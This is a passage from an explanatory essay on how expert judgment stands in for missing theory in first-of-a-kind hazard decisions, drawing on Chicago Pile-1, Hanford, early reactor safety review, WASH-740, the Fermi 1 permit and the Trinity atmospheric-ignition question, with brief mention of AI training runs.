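# How expert judgment substitutes for missing theory in first-of-a-kind hazard decisions

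## What kind of decision is this, and what are experts asked to supply?

A first-of-a-kind hazard decision is a choice to proceed with, delay or refuse an activity that has no operating record and could do grave harm. NASA faced one in July 1969, when Apollo 11 was due to bring three astronauts and a load of rock back from the Moon. Officials had worried for years that lunar microbes might survive the trip and cause disease on Earth. According to Physics World's *Microbes and the Moon*, nobody knew whether the Moon was sterile or what water it might have. The obvious way to find out was to bring back lunar soil, which was the step that worried people. NASA went ahead, with a plan to quarantine the crew, the instruments, the samples and the spacecraft. The Moon turned out to be lifeless. That was fortunate, because the historian Dagomar Degroot found that the precautions were inadequate, as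 Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck*.

At such a moment, specialists contribute expert judgment, a conclusion about something that neither data nor accepted theory settles. This judgment informs a go/no-go decision, in which a named person or body either allows an activity to start, continue or restart, or stops it.

Similar decisions have come up since the start of the nuclear age. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test, after some of its physicists had asked whether the heat could ignite the atmosphere. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Some feared this would create a new pathogen, and biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set rules. Gain-of-function research,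 which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, is disputed where it could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 1999 media reports suggested that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator near New York, might destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger. The newest case is the AI training run, the computation that produces or further develops an AI model, when the result may be more capable than any earlier model.

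### Three gaps

What experts lack varies between first-of-a-kind hazard decisions. Sometimes there is no theory at all, so nobody can say which quantities matter or what to measure. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a late-2023 comparison of several such episodes, places 1970s recombinant DNA research in this group, along with AI, because AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk. The Manhattan Project physicists had no safe way to test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they understood the relevant physics well enough to calculate it.

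In other cases the theory is adequate but its inputs are missing. At a 2014 symposium, summarised by the National Academies in *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Charles Haas of Drexel University went through the standard steps of a risk assessment. Two of these steps are estimating how many people an agent would reach and how the chance of illness rises with the dose. Haas said that participants in the gain-of-function debate had given little attention to either step and had gone straight to the overall risk. There was probably little information available on the effect of dose, particularly for the MERS virus.

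Some inputs cannot be obtained in practice. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg considered an experiment to test whether 150 millirems of radiation, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted, raises the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. The experiment would need about eight billion mice for 95% confidence, and 195 million even for 60%. Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for such questions of fact that science cannot answer. A letter to the journal that ran the essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The difference matters here because delaying a decision helps only if an answer is coming.

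A theory with good inputs may still omit something. Analysts estimate the probability of a reactor accident by tracing chains of component failures, and they often know from tests how reliable each component is. But as Weinberg pointed out, they cannot prove that they have identified every way a reactor can fail. The best-known study of this kind, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, drew that objection. Its reviewers, quoted by the National Academies, could not tell whether its estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

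The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses similar categories in its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017), which covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) such as the 1975 study. The guidance separates model uncertainty (several ways to represent something, none clearly more correct), parameter uncertainty (in the input values) and completeness uncertainty (about whatever the analysis leaves out). Model uncertainty is only a loose match for the corresponding gap among the three, because an engineer with several rival models of a pump seal knows far more than a biologist in 1974 who had no model. The NRC also focused the guidance on reactors already in operation, and warns that new designs will bring sources of uncertainty that it does not address.

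### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if more data or a better model might reduce it, and aleatory if the analyst sees no such prospect. For example, uncertainty about a fixed number in a sealed envelope is epistemic, while uncertainty about a roulette wheel is aleatory because the wheel stays unpredictable however long you study it. Most engineering problems contain both. Wind is random, but engineers also have to estimate its long-run pattern from a limited record. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe this as looking "with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

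Insurers can price fire insurance because thousands of houses burn every year, but an event that has never happened has no past cases to count. Weinberg's example was a catastrophic reactor accident with a calculated probability of one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure by observation would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then the expected number of accidents would be one.

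Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They define the probability scale with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you give your horse a probability of 0.632, you are as confident that it will win as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. A person can have that much confidence about something that will happen once or not at all, so on this view having little data is no reason to avoid probabilities. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* discusses a Norwegian mountainside where up to 100 million cubic metres of rock may slide, and argues that with so little data it is a mistake to interpret the probability as a frequency.

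The difficulty is where the number comes from. Kaplan and Garrick revise it with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence:

$$p(\varphi \mid E) = \frac{p(\varphi)\, p(E \mid \varphi)}{p(E)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the unknown yearly frequency of some accident, $p(\varphi)$ is what the analyst believed about it beforehand, and $E$ is the evidence. They apply the rule even to accidents that nobody has thought of, which they put in a category called "other". The evidence about that category is that no such accident has happened in all the years of operation so far. If accidents arrive at random, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\varphi T}$, so a long quiet record makes high values of $\varphi$ hard to believe. Before the first start, though, $T$ is zero and $e^{-\varphi T}$ equals 1 whatever $\varphi$ is. The analyst ends with the belief they started with.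 In a first-of-a-kind hazard decision that starting belief carries nearly all the weight, and it is what people ask experts to supply. (Experience with related things can inform it, which is why experts work so hard to find some.)

The argument over Trinity shows how easily people confuse frequency with probability. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, later replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Bethe also thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, so the figure is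 disputed. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Bethe was talking about the frequency, which was zero. A physicist in 1945 could have agreed that the frequency was zero and still put a small probability on argument error, the possibility that a safety argument rests on a false premise, an omission or a wrong calculation.

### Forms of argument

Experts seldom offer a bare belief. They argue for it, and in these cases the arguments take six forms, often several at once.

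A bounding argument makes every uncertain assumption as unfavourable as is plausible and shows that the harm still does not follow. For example, a driver low on fuel might assume the worst mileage her car has ever given and find that she would still get home. In a 1946 report, Manhattan Project physicists made a bounding argument that a section of the atmosphere, however hot it became, would lose more energy to radiation than the reactions in it could supply. Such an argument works only if the theory is good enough to show which assumptions are unfavourable, and if some margin remains between the worst case and harm. Its main weakness is that it also requires a complete list of what could matter. The NRC accepts bounding analysis for items that the analyst knows are missing from a model, but uses other methods, such as safety margins, for unknown omissions.

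If a risky process has already occurred many times in nature without the feared result, experts can make a natural-experiment argument that it is safe. The collider's reviewers noted that cosmic rays constantly bombard the Moon and the Moon is still there. From this they derived upper limits on the probability of disaster, ranging from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion depending on their assumptions. The range is wide because the argument mainly requires the natural process to resemble the artificial one in whatever respect matters, and it takes some theory to know what matters. Someone must also have been able to observe the bad result. AI Impacts doubts a related collider argument because the Earth's survival is weak evidence if its destruction would have left nobody to record it.

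In a staged approach, people take small steps, predicting the result of each and measuring it before they allow the next. Someone testing pond ice does something similar by putting one foot down near the bank and listening before moving further out. This works if the danger grows gradually, shows itself early and leaves time to stop. Engineers can learn in a similar way from prototypes, but not for every technology. Weinberg noted that manufacturers build and test full-scale jet engines, but nobody builds a trial Aswan Dam or waits for a century of service before starting the next dam. Atmospheric ignition ruled out trial and error because a bad result would have left no survivors to learn from it.

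Containment means physical or biological barriers that limit harm if the hazard turns out to be real. The Asilomar biologists wanted its strength to match the estimated risk. Barriers can protect people even when nobody understands the hazard, but matching them to the risk requires estimating it, and the barriers have to hold. For years, Soviet engineers built pressurised water reactors without containment shells. Weinberg reports that they considered a catastrophic accident incredible and thought a shell would not help if the accident were severe enough. They later added the shells. Barriers also depend on the people who work behind them. At the gain-of-function symposium, Gavin Huntley-Fenner, a human-factors consultant, attributed 60 to 80% of aviation accidents to human factors.

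One way to judge a new hazard is to use the record of a familiar one. A parent who has watched a child ride a bicycle safely will probably allow a scooter. The comparison works only if the same things cause harm in both activities. Haas wondered whether the safety records of existing high-containment laboratories were enough to judge the risk of accidents in gain-of-function research. Comparing only the probabilities of two hazards can also mislead. AI Impacts observes that three in a million is about the risk of dying in a single skydive, but a skydiver chooses the risk and puts only one life in danger.

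Finally, an expert may state a probability, as a plumber might give an old boiler one chance in four of failing before spring. Organisers can collect such figures by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing estimates from experts and combining them. The figures are more useful the better calibrated the experts are, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A plumber can improve his estimates by seeing hundreds of boilers and learning which ones failed, but experts judging the first reactor have no such record to learn from. For AI, the estimates of the probability of catastrophe that AI Impacts quoted in 2023 ranged from about 1% to near certainty, which suggests that the experts were not all reading the same evidence in the same way.

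What is missing limits which arguments experts can use. If only the inputs are missing, a bounding argument can be very strong, because the analyst can calculate the outcome using the worst values. If the worry is that the analysis has left something out, small steps and barriers are more useful, since neither depends entirely on having thought of everything. If there is no theory at all, bounding is mostly unavailable, and experts have to rely on caution, analogy and stated probabilities.

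### How likely, and how much is too much?

So far the question has been how likely harm is and how bad it would be, which is a matter of fact. Even a perfect theory would not settle how much risk to accept, and on whose behalf, because that is a question of value. Haas told the symposium that "acceptable" risk was a matter for policy. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk for the benefits that come with it. In their view, a risk stops being acceptable once someone finds a safer way to get the same benefits.

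The same probability can seem tolerable or unacceptable depending on whose lives are counted. AI Impacts multiplied Compton's reported three in a million by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and got roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Including people who might live in the future raises the figure to 30 million using the lowest estimate it cites of how many there could be, and far more using the highest.

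Physicists disagreed about how small the collider's chance of causing disaster had to be. One review put the chance at no more than two in 100 million and called it safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2000 that this came to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would let the experiment run if it were certain to kill 120 people. He proposed an acceptable risk of at most one in $10^{15}$ per year, or one in $10^{22}$ with future lives included. The laboratory's own committee at first described its bounds on the risk as "a comfortable margin of error", but it dropped the phrase from its final report and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

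Values also enter earlier, when analysts choose what to measure. Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University told the gain-of-function symposium that even "risk of death" can mean the chance that somebody dies or the years of life lost. He added that people may weigh a death differently if the victim was young, accepted the risk voluntarily or belongs to a future generation. Who bears the risk matters especially in gain-of-function research, because a pandemic could reach anyone in the world. Huntley-Fenner warned at the symposium that the benefits could go to science while the risks fall on public health.

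Experts can blur the two questions without meaning to. Weinberg gives the example of a boiling water reactor whose safety rods all fail just as its turbine trips. Everyone agrees that catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further countermeasures. Specialists also agree that all the rods failing together is extremely improbable, but they disagree about whether to call it incredible. An expert who calls it incredible is estimating a probability and also deciding that it is low enough to ignore. Weinberg thought that a scientist's most important duty in such a debate was to make clear where the science ends, and admitted that experts often disagree about where that is.

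## How were the first nuclear reactors cleared to start?

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, stood in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's disused football stadium. ("Pile" was the early word for a reactor.) Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, approved the site on his own authority. He relied on Enrico Fermi's calculation of how fast the reaction could grow, which was based on more than a year of measurements on piles too small to sustain a chain reaction.

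### A reaction slow enough to steer

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split, or fission, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. These can split other nuclei. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi compared the process to a rubbish heap that catches fire by itself, where small burning scraps ignite their neighbours until the whole heap is burning.

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, $k$, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If 1,000 fissions lead to 990 more, the reaction dies away. If they lead to exactly 1,000, $k$ is 1 and the pile is "critical", meaning the reaction sustains itself at a steady level. If $k$ is above 1, the reaction grows. Some neutrons escape through the pile's surface, and impurities absorb others. A bigger pile has less surface for its volume, so $k$ rises as the pile grows.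 Cadmium absorbs neutrons strongly, so pushing a cadmium rod into the pile lowers $k$ and pulling it out raises $k$.

The speed of growth matters as much as the direction. If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, the power would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in a time

$$\tau = \frac{\ell}{k-1}$$

where $\ell$ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper from 1955, put $\ell$ at about a thousandth of a second for large reactors that use slowed-down neutrons, as Chicago's did. With its rods out, Chicago Pile-1 had a $k$ of about 1.0006. On those figures its power would have doubled in little more than a second, which is no speed for a man pulling a rod by hand.

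A small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, come out late. Physicists had known about these delayed neutrons since 1939. The fragments of split nuclei emit them over up to about 80 seconds, and as long as $k-1$ is smaller than their share, the reaction depends on them to grow and so grows slowly. Fermi (1952) recorded in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his wartime report on the pile, that the intensity doubled about once a minute with all the cadmium out. With a rod only one centimetre from its critical position, the corresponding change took about four hours. Operators could hold the pile steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure.

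This works only until $k-1$ exceeds the delayed share. Beyond that, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and the fast formula applies. In an example from McCullough and colleagues, a large reactor one percentage point past that threshold multiplies its power by 1,000 in 0.7 seconds. So the Chicago physicists had to know $k$ to within a fraction of a percent before they pulled out the last rod.

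### Measuring towards the answer

Fermi's group first built thirty smaller piles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a history based on interviews with people who were there. None of these piles could sustain a chain reaction, but the group could use the pattern of neutron intensity inside one to calculate the neutron multiplication factor, $k$, for an infinitely large pile of the same material. For the two main arrangements used in the final pile, $k$ was about 1.04 and 1.07. The final pile was about 20 times larger than its predecessors, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. Because the extrapolation was so large, the group kept measuring during construction.

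Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and every night the group measured them by leaving a piece of indium foil near the centre of the growing pile. If the material had a $k$ of exactly 1 at infinite size, the neutron intensity at the centre, $A$, would grow with the square of the pile's effective radius, $R$, and the ratio $R^2/A$ would stay constant as the group added layers. If $k$ is higher, $A$ grows faster and approaches infinity as the pile nears the critical size, so $R^2/A$ falls to zero. Fermi's readings gave a ratio of 390 at the 15th layer, 229 at the 29th, 70 at the 45th and 25 at the 51st. The curve through those points reached zero at about layer 56, and the group stopped at layer 57. Well before then, they had put cadmium strips into the pile, which they carefully removed once a day to check how close it was to critical.

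Fermi found afterwards that the small piles had led his group to underestimate $k$ by about 0.003 or 0.004, so the pile went critical at a smaller size than the design assumed. The group had ordered a huge square balloon to enclose it, in case they needed to pump out the air to save neutrons, but never used it. The error was small but dangerous, because they would have overshot the critical size if they had stacked up the full design before measuring anything. Instead, the group found the error from nightly foil readings while it was still harmless.

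The startup on 2 December 1942 followed the same pattern. George Weil, a young physicist, operated the last control rod, which was marked in feet and inches, while Fermi watched the instruments from a balcony. At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull the rod out to 13 feet. The counters sped up. Fermi pointed to a spot on the chart and said the pen would climb that far and level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, then twice more before noon. According to the Department of Energy, Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the indicators. At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed in because its trip point was too low, and Fermi had the team break for lunch.

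At 3:25 that afternoon, Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out one more foot and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did. Accounts differ on how long the pile then ran and how it was stopped. It ran for 28 minutes according to the Department of Energy, but Fermi shut it down in under five according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). In the popular version, Fermi called for the emergency rod, but according to his own report, the automatic safety device stopped the reaction at about half a watt.

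This was a staged approach under nearly ideal conditions. Any of Fermi's predictions could have proved wrong, and if the pen had climbed past his mark, he would have learned that his theory was off while $k$ was still below 1. The danger grew gradually, the instruments showed it early, and the delayed neutrons left time to act. The Trinity test, two and a half years later, could not be done in stages like this.

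The group also prepared for being wrong. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. The pile also had automatic rods and a weighted emergency rod held by a rope. Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe, and three men waited on a platform above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. The pile had little containment and, according to the National Park Service's *Chicago, IL*, no radiation shielding or cooling, so its safety depended on keeping the reaction small.

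### Compton's decision

Compton had planned to build the reactor in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles southwest of Chicago, but construction workers there went on strike, and by late October 1942 the buildings clearly would not be ready until the end of the year. Fermi suggested using the stadium in the city instead. Compton checked Fermi's calculations, which indicated that the reaction would take some minutes to double its power, and concluded that there would be "ample time for adjustments", as UChicago News quotes from his memoir.

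Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, a lawyer by training. He thought Hutchins could not judge the hazard independently and would have had to say no to protect the university. "And this answer would have been wrong", Compton wrote. People still argue, as he did, that someone who cannot assess the technical argument should not have a veto. But Hutchins was responsible for the people nearby, whether or not he could check the physics.

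According to *A Brief Scare*, a chapter of the history *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, Compton also did not tell the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists who oversaw the bomb programme, or General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of it, about the plan. When the committee members found out in November, they imagined a chain reaction running wild in Chicago. Groves and a group of scientists that included Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer then reviewed the project for several days and concluded that the experiment posed little danger, rested on sound theory and would probably yield plutonium as predicted. In Groves's memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton*, Compton does raise the idea with Groves, who has "serious misgivings" and tells him so. In both versions, Compton made the proposal and Groves let it go ahead.

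Everyone in this chain wanted the pile to run. They feared that Germany was ahead, and the Army was already negotiating with DuPont to build a $350 million plutonium plant based on a reactor nobody had yet operated. Chicago's main protection was the quality of the physics. The review added a second look by capable people, but it came after Compton had made up his mind, and it took only days.

### Hanford's spare channels

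The plant was built at Hanford, Washington. Its first reactor, B Reactor, had a design power of 250 megawatts, more than a million times the 200 watts at which Chicago Pile-1 had peaked. Operators started it late on 26 September 1944. Within hours it reached about 9 megawatts, then its power began to fall. The operators withdrew the control rods further to maintain power, but by the next evening the rods were fully out and the reactor had shut itself down. Some hours later it could run again, but its power fell again.

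The physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause from the timing. One of the fission fragments decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium does. The longer the reactor ran, the more xenon built up, until $k$ fell below 1. Once the reaction stopped, the xenon decayed with a half-life of about nine hours and $k$ recovered. The staged approach had missed this because small steps reveal only effects already present at small scale, and the earlier piles had run at too low a power for the xenon to matter.

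The design worked because it had room for extra fuel. The Chicago physicists had called for about 1,500 channels to hold uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, who were used to chemical plants that never performed quite as the chemists promised, had insisted on 2,004, and some of the physicists had complained about the cost and the delay. Filling the extra channels added enough uranium to outweigh the xenon, and the reactor reached full power early in 1945. Wheeler had worried beforehand that some fission product might absorb neutrons. No one could have said which one or how strongly, but DuPont's engineers did not need to know this to add a margin.

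In that sense, the margin substituted for a theory that nobody had. It worked because the engineers had chosen the right quantity to provide in excess, and because extra fuel could make up for a shortage of neutrons. The surprise was also benign, since xenon stopped the reaction. The margin protected the Army against a reactor that would not run. An unforeseen effect that raised $k$ would have been dangerous, and extra fuel would have made it worse. Hanford relied mainly on its remote location to keep the public safe.

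### Trials on paper

By 1950 reviewers on the Reactor Safeguard Committee were worried about such an effect at Hanford. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, set up the committee in June 1947. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years, and his friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the reviewers' alarm at newly recognised hazards that might cause a more violent runaway than anyone had imagined.

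Teller thought that reactor builders could not learn by trial and error, as other industries had. A mistake in a car might kill ten people and a mistake in an aeroplane 150, but a mistake in a reactor could endanger a whole city. He concluded that "the trials had to be on paper" (quoted in Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). The committee asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would make it impossible. Its members then tried to think of a plausible accident worse than any the designers had discussed. If they succeeded, they judged the analysis inadequate.

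The committee's first engineer objected at once. He told Teller that safeguards should come from experience, not theory, and that reactors were so new that there was no basis for setting any. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. His objection identified the procedure's weak point, which is that it bounds the hazard by the worst accident a group of experts can think of. Having reviewers challenge the designers makes the list of accidents longer, but both groups were drawing on the same few years of experience. Still, the engineer's alternative was to wait for accidents, and it is hard to see what else the committee could have done.

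The AEC consulted the committee only on technical hazards. The AEC's five commissioners themselves decided how to weigh safety against the rest of the programme.

Where the committee could not rule an accident out, it used distance. Its 1950 rule of thumb gave the radius of the area around a reactor where nobody should live:

$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

with $R$ in miles and $P$ the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a 250,000-kilowatt reactor, the square root is 500 and the radius is 5 miles, which makes an empty circle of about 79 square miles. Quadrupling the power doubles the radius. The rule required no estimate of how likely an accident was. It assumed that the reactor's contents could get out, and asked only how much there was. For Chicago Pile-1 at 200 watts it would have given 24 feet, even though nobody had ever run a reactor before.

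The main hazard was the fission products that build up inside a reactor. McCullough and colleagues calculated that a 250,000-kilowatt reactor makes about 100 kilograms of them in a year, and that a day after shutdown these are as radioactive as 300 tons of radium. They also keep producing heat, about 7% of normal power one second after the chain reaction stops and some 1,700 kilowatts a day later. If the cooling fails, that can be enough to melt the fuel. The three wrote that nobody had yet died in a runaway reactor because everyone had been "exceedingly lucky", and that the luck could not be expected to last. They also made a moral distinction between workers, who accept the risk knowingly, and neighbours, who may not know the reactor is there.

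A five-mile exclusion zone made little sense for power stations, which have to be fairly close to their customers, so McCullough, who by then chaired the successor body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, pressed for gas-tight buildings to replace distance as the safeguard. Engineers needed to know what such a building must withstand, and the standard became the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that reviewers considered believable. By 1962 the AEC's siting rules required applicants to calculate how much radiation would reach the neighbours after such an accident and to set their boundaries accordingly.

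Teller had asked for the worst possible accident, but the newer test was based on the worst credible one, which relied on an unstated estimate of probability. Weinberg's complaint about the word "incredible" applies here. In 1966, reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a melted core might break through the containment building. Until then, according to Weinberg, whom Wellock quotes, reactor experts could argue that even the worst accident would release nothing. After that, they had to argue that a severe release was possible but very improbable, so they needed the numerical probability they had been avoiding.

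### WASH-740 and the missing number

In 1950 the Reactor Safeguard Committee said it would stop worrying about Hanford if someone could show that the chance of disaster was one in a million. General Electric, which ran the site, had too little operating experience to estimate that chance.

In 1956, while Congress was considering a limit on the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, its atomic energy committee asked the AEC how much harm the worst accident might do. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in 1957 with a study called WASH-740, which considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat about 30 miles from a large city. In the best case, the containment held and nobody died. In the worst case, the cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed, and half the fission products escaped in bad weather. WASH-740 estimated that this would kill 3,400 people, injure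 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage.

The AEC asked experts to estimate the probability. Some refused because, they said, a figure for something so uncertain would be meaningless. Others acknowledged the same uncertainty but gave estimates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The study reported both the refusals and the range. It stated that everyone agreed the chance was "exceedingly low", but that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low.

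That was honest and kept the experts' doubts in view, but the experts agreed less than they appeared to. If every such accident caused the worst-case death toll, the highest estimate of the odds implies an average of one death per reactor about every 30 years, and the lowest implies one every 300,000 years. Odds that differ by a factor of 10,000 call for different policies, even if people describe them all as "exceedingly low". Readers were left with a precise number for the deaths and only a phrase for the odds, so it is not surprising that they remembered the deaths. A later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called the study an "albatross around our necks".

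In 1964 Congress asked for an update, and this time the AEC commissioned probability estimates. One contractor used the short operating record of existing reactors and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have up to two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which combined judgement with data on component failures, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update. Although the second estimate looked more informative, nothing in it could be checked, while the first was weak but sound because it rested on a short record without a major accident.

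### Fermi 1

While the WASH-740 analysts were still at work, the AEC had to decide whether to approve a real reactor. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to build a 100-megawatt power station at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, seven miles from the city of Monroe and 29 miles from Detroit. The reactor, which the group named after Fermi, was a fast breeder, designed to make at least as much fuel as it used. A fast breeder has nothing to slow its neutrons down, so one generation follows another in about a millionth of a second. If the chain reaction ever grows without needing its delayed neutrons, there is far less time to stop it than in a reactor that slows its neutrons. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, carried away the heat.

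The only comparable machine was a small experimental breeder in Idaho. Under some conditions, its reaction strengthened as the fuel heated up, whereas in a safe reactor it would weaken. On 29 November 1955, scientists there were testing this effect when an operator misunderstood an order and used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones. The incident lasted about two seconds and melted part of the core. The scientists later traced the effect to fuel rods bowing in the heat.

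McCullough's committee reported on 6 June 1956 that it knew of no facts or calculations showing that Cisler's reactor would be unsafe. But it found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee asked for a programme of experiments, and thought it "impossible to say" whether these would provide answers on the company's schedule.

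Committee members differed in how confident they were when they agreed on that phrase, though their unanimous letter didn't show it. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, told AEC officials that he was about 95% confident and that some colleagues were as low as 50%. In a further note, Brooks wrote that he worried most about the surprises that new technologies always produced, many of which could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affected safety. Experiments could answer only the questions people had already thought of, so finding the others would require building and running a prototype, which some members wanted done at a remote site.

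Brooks also thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide what probability of an accident it would accept. The commissioners made that decision on 1 August. Their staff told them that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they felt about solving them. The staff recommended a conditional permit that would let the company build the reactor but not operate it until it had resolved the problems. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such terms, but he thought the chances of success were very good and feared delaying an important programme. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Thomas Murray opposed.

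The argument for the permit was reasonable, since an unfuelled reactor cannot melt. McCullough told his committee that he did not think the AEC had gone against the committee's advice, and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". But the AEC handled the permit poorly. In June, before the agency had ruled on the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. In July the AEC asked Congress to keep the committee's letter confidential. The commissioners later learned that a senior official had given the company a copy in June, and in October they released the letter and told Congress that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

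Three trade unions with members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC for a hearing at the end of August. The unions had mixed motives, since organised labour wanted the government to build reactors, it was an election year, and Democrats in Congress had encouraged them. But they made a serious legal argument that the law required the AEC to find a reactor safe to operate at its site before anyone started building it. Once a company had spent its money on a plant, they said, the pressure to let it run would be irresistible. The AEC replied that Cisler's group was taking that financial risk knowingly and that nobody had promised it an operating licence. An AEC official warned the agency's consultants that testifying voluntarily for the unions might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no atomic expert did so.

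The AEC upheld its own permit in 1959. In June 1960 a federal appeals court struck it down by two votes to one. Judge Henry Edgerton wrote that the AEC needed a clear finding of safety before construction, and compelling reasons to put a reactor near so many people. Warren Burger dissented, arguing that the agency had to be free to go step by step because the science was so uncertain. A year later, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*, the Supreme Court sided with the AEC by seven to two, without deciding whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Brennan held that the law allowed a provisional safety finding before construction if the AEC made a definite one before operation. He would not assume that the agency would bend its standards to rescue an investment. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called this a "light-hearted approach" to a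 deadly process.

Fermi 1 first went critical in August 1963. On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went off in the containment building while operators were raising the reactor's power, which was still well below the licensed level. The operators shut the reactor down. A piece of zirconium plate had come loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two assemblies had partly melted. Designers had added the plates late, as a precaution in case of a meltdown. Nobody was hurt, and no significant radioactivity escaped. Repairs and investigation took almost four years. The reactor restarted in 1970, ran for a short time and closed permanently in 1972.

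The AEC and the company can fairly say that the public came to no harm. The conditional permit gave them seven years to work on the problems the committee had listed, and none of those problems caused the accident. The operators were raising the power in steps, the alarms worked, and little fuel melted. The unions can say that they had warned of a fuel melting near Detroit and that one happened within about three years of startup. Its cause, which no one had analysed, lay in a part meant to make the reactor safer. The unions can add that the accident happened at low power partly through good planning and partly through luck. They had also predicted irresistible pressure to license the plant. The AEC did license it, but it would also have done so if the company had simply met its conditions.

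The loose metal plate closely fits Brooks's forecast that the trouble would come from some trivial detail nobody had thought to test. But a single accident with no casualties cannot show whether the risk was acceptable in 1956.

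## How did physicists rule out igniting the atmosphere before the Trinity test?

In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley, California, to work out what an atomic bomb would involve. They had been discussing whether the bomb's heat could start fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun, in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan that Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if such a bomb went off in it. Teller pointed out that two nuclei of nitrogen, which is in air, can also react and give off energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough for that, the reaction might heat the air next to it and spread through the whole atmosphere.

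Since nobody could try a small version first, the physicists had to settle the question on paper.

### Three years of checking

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and took a train to see Arthur Compton, then his superior. Compton was on holiday in Michigan, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. According to Compton's memoir, they concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. The science writer Philip Ball reports in Nautilus that they decided to continue work on the bomb in the meantime because they feared that Germany would build one first.

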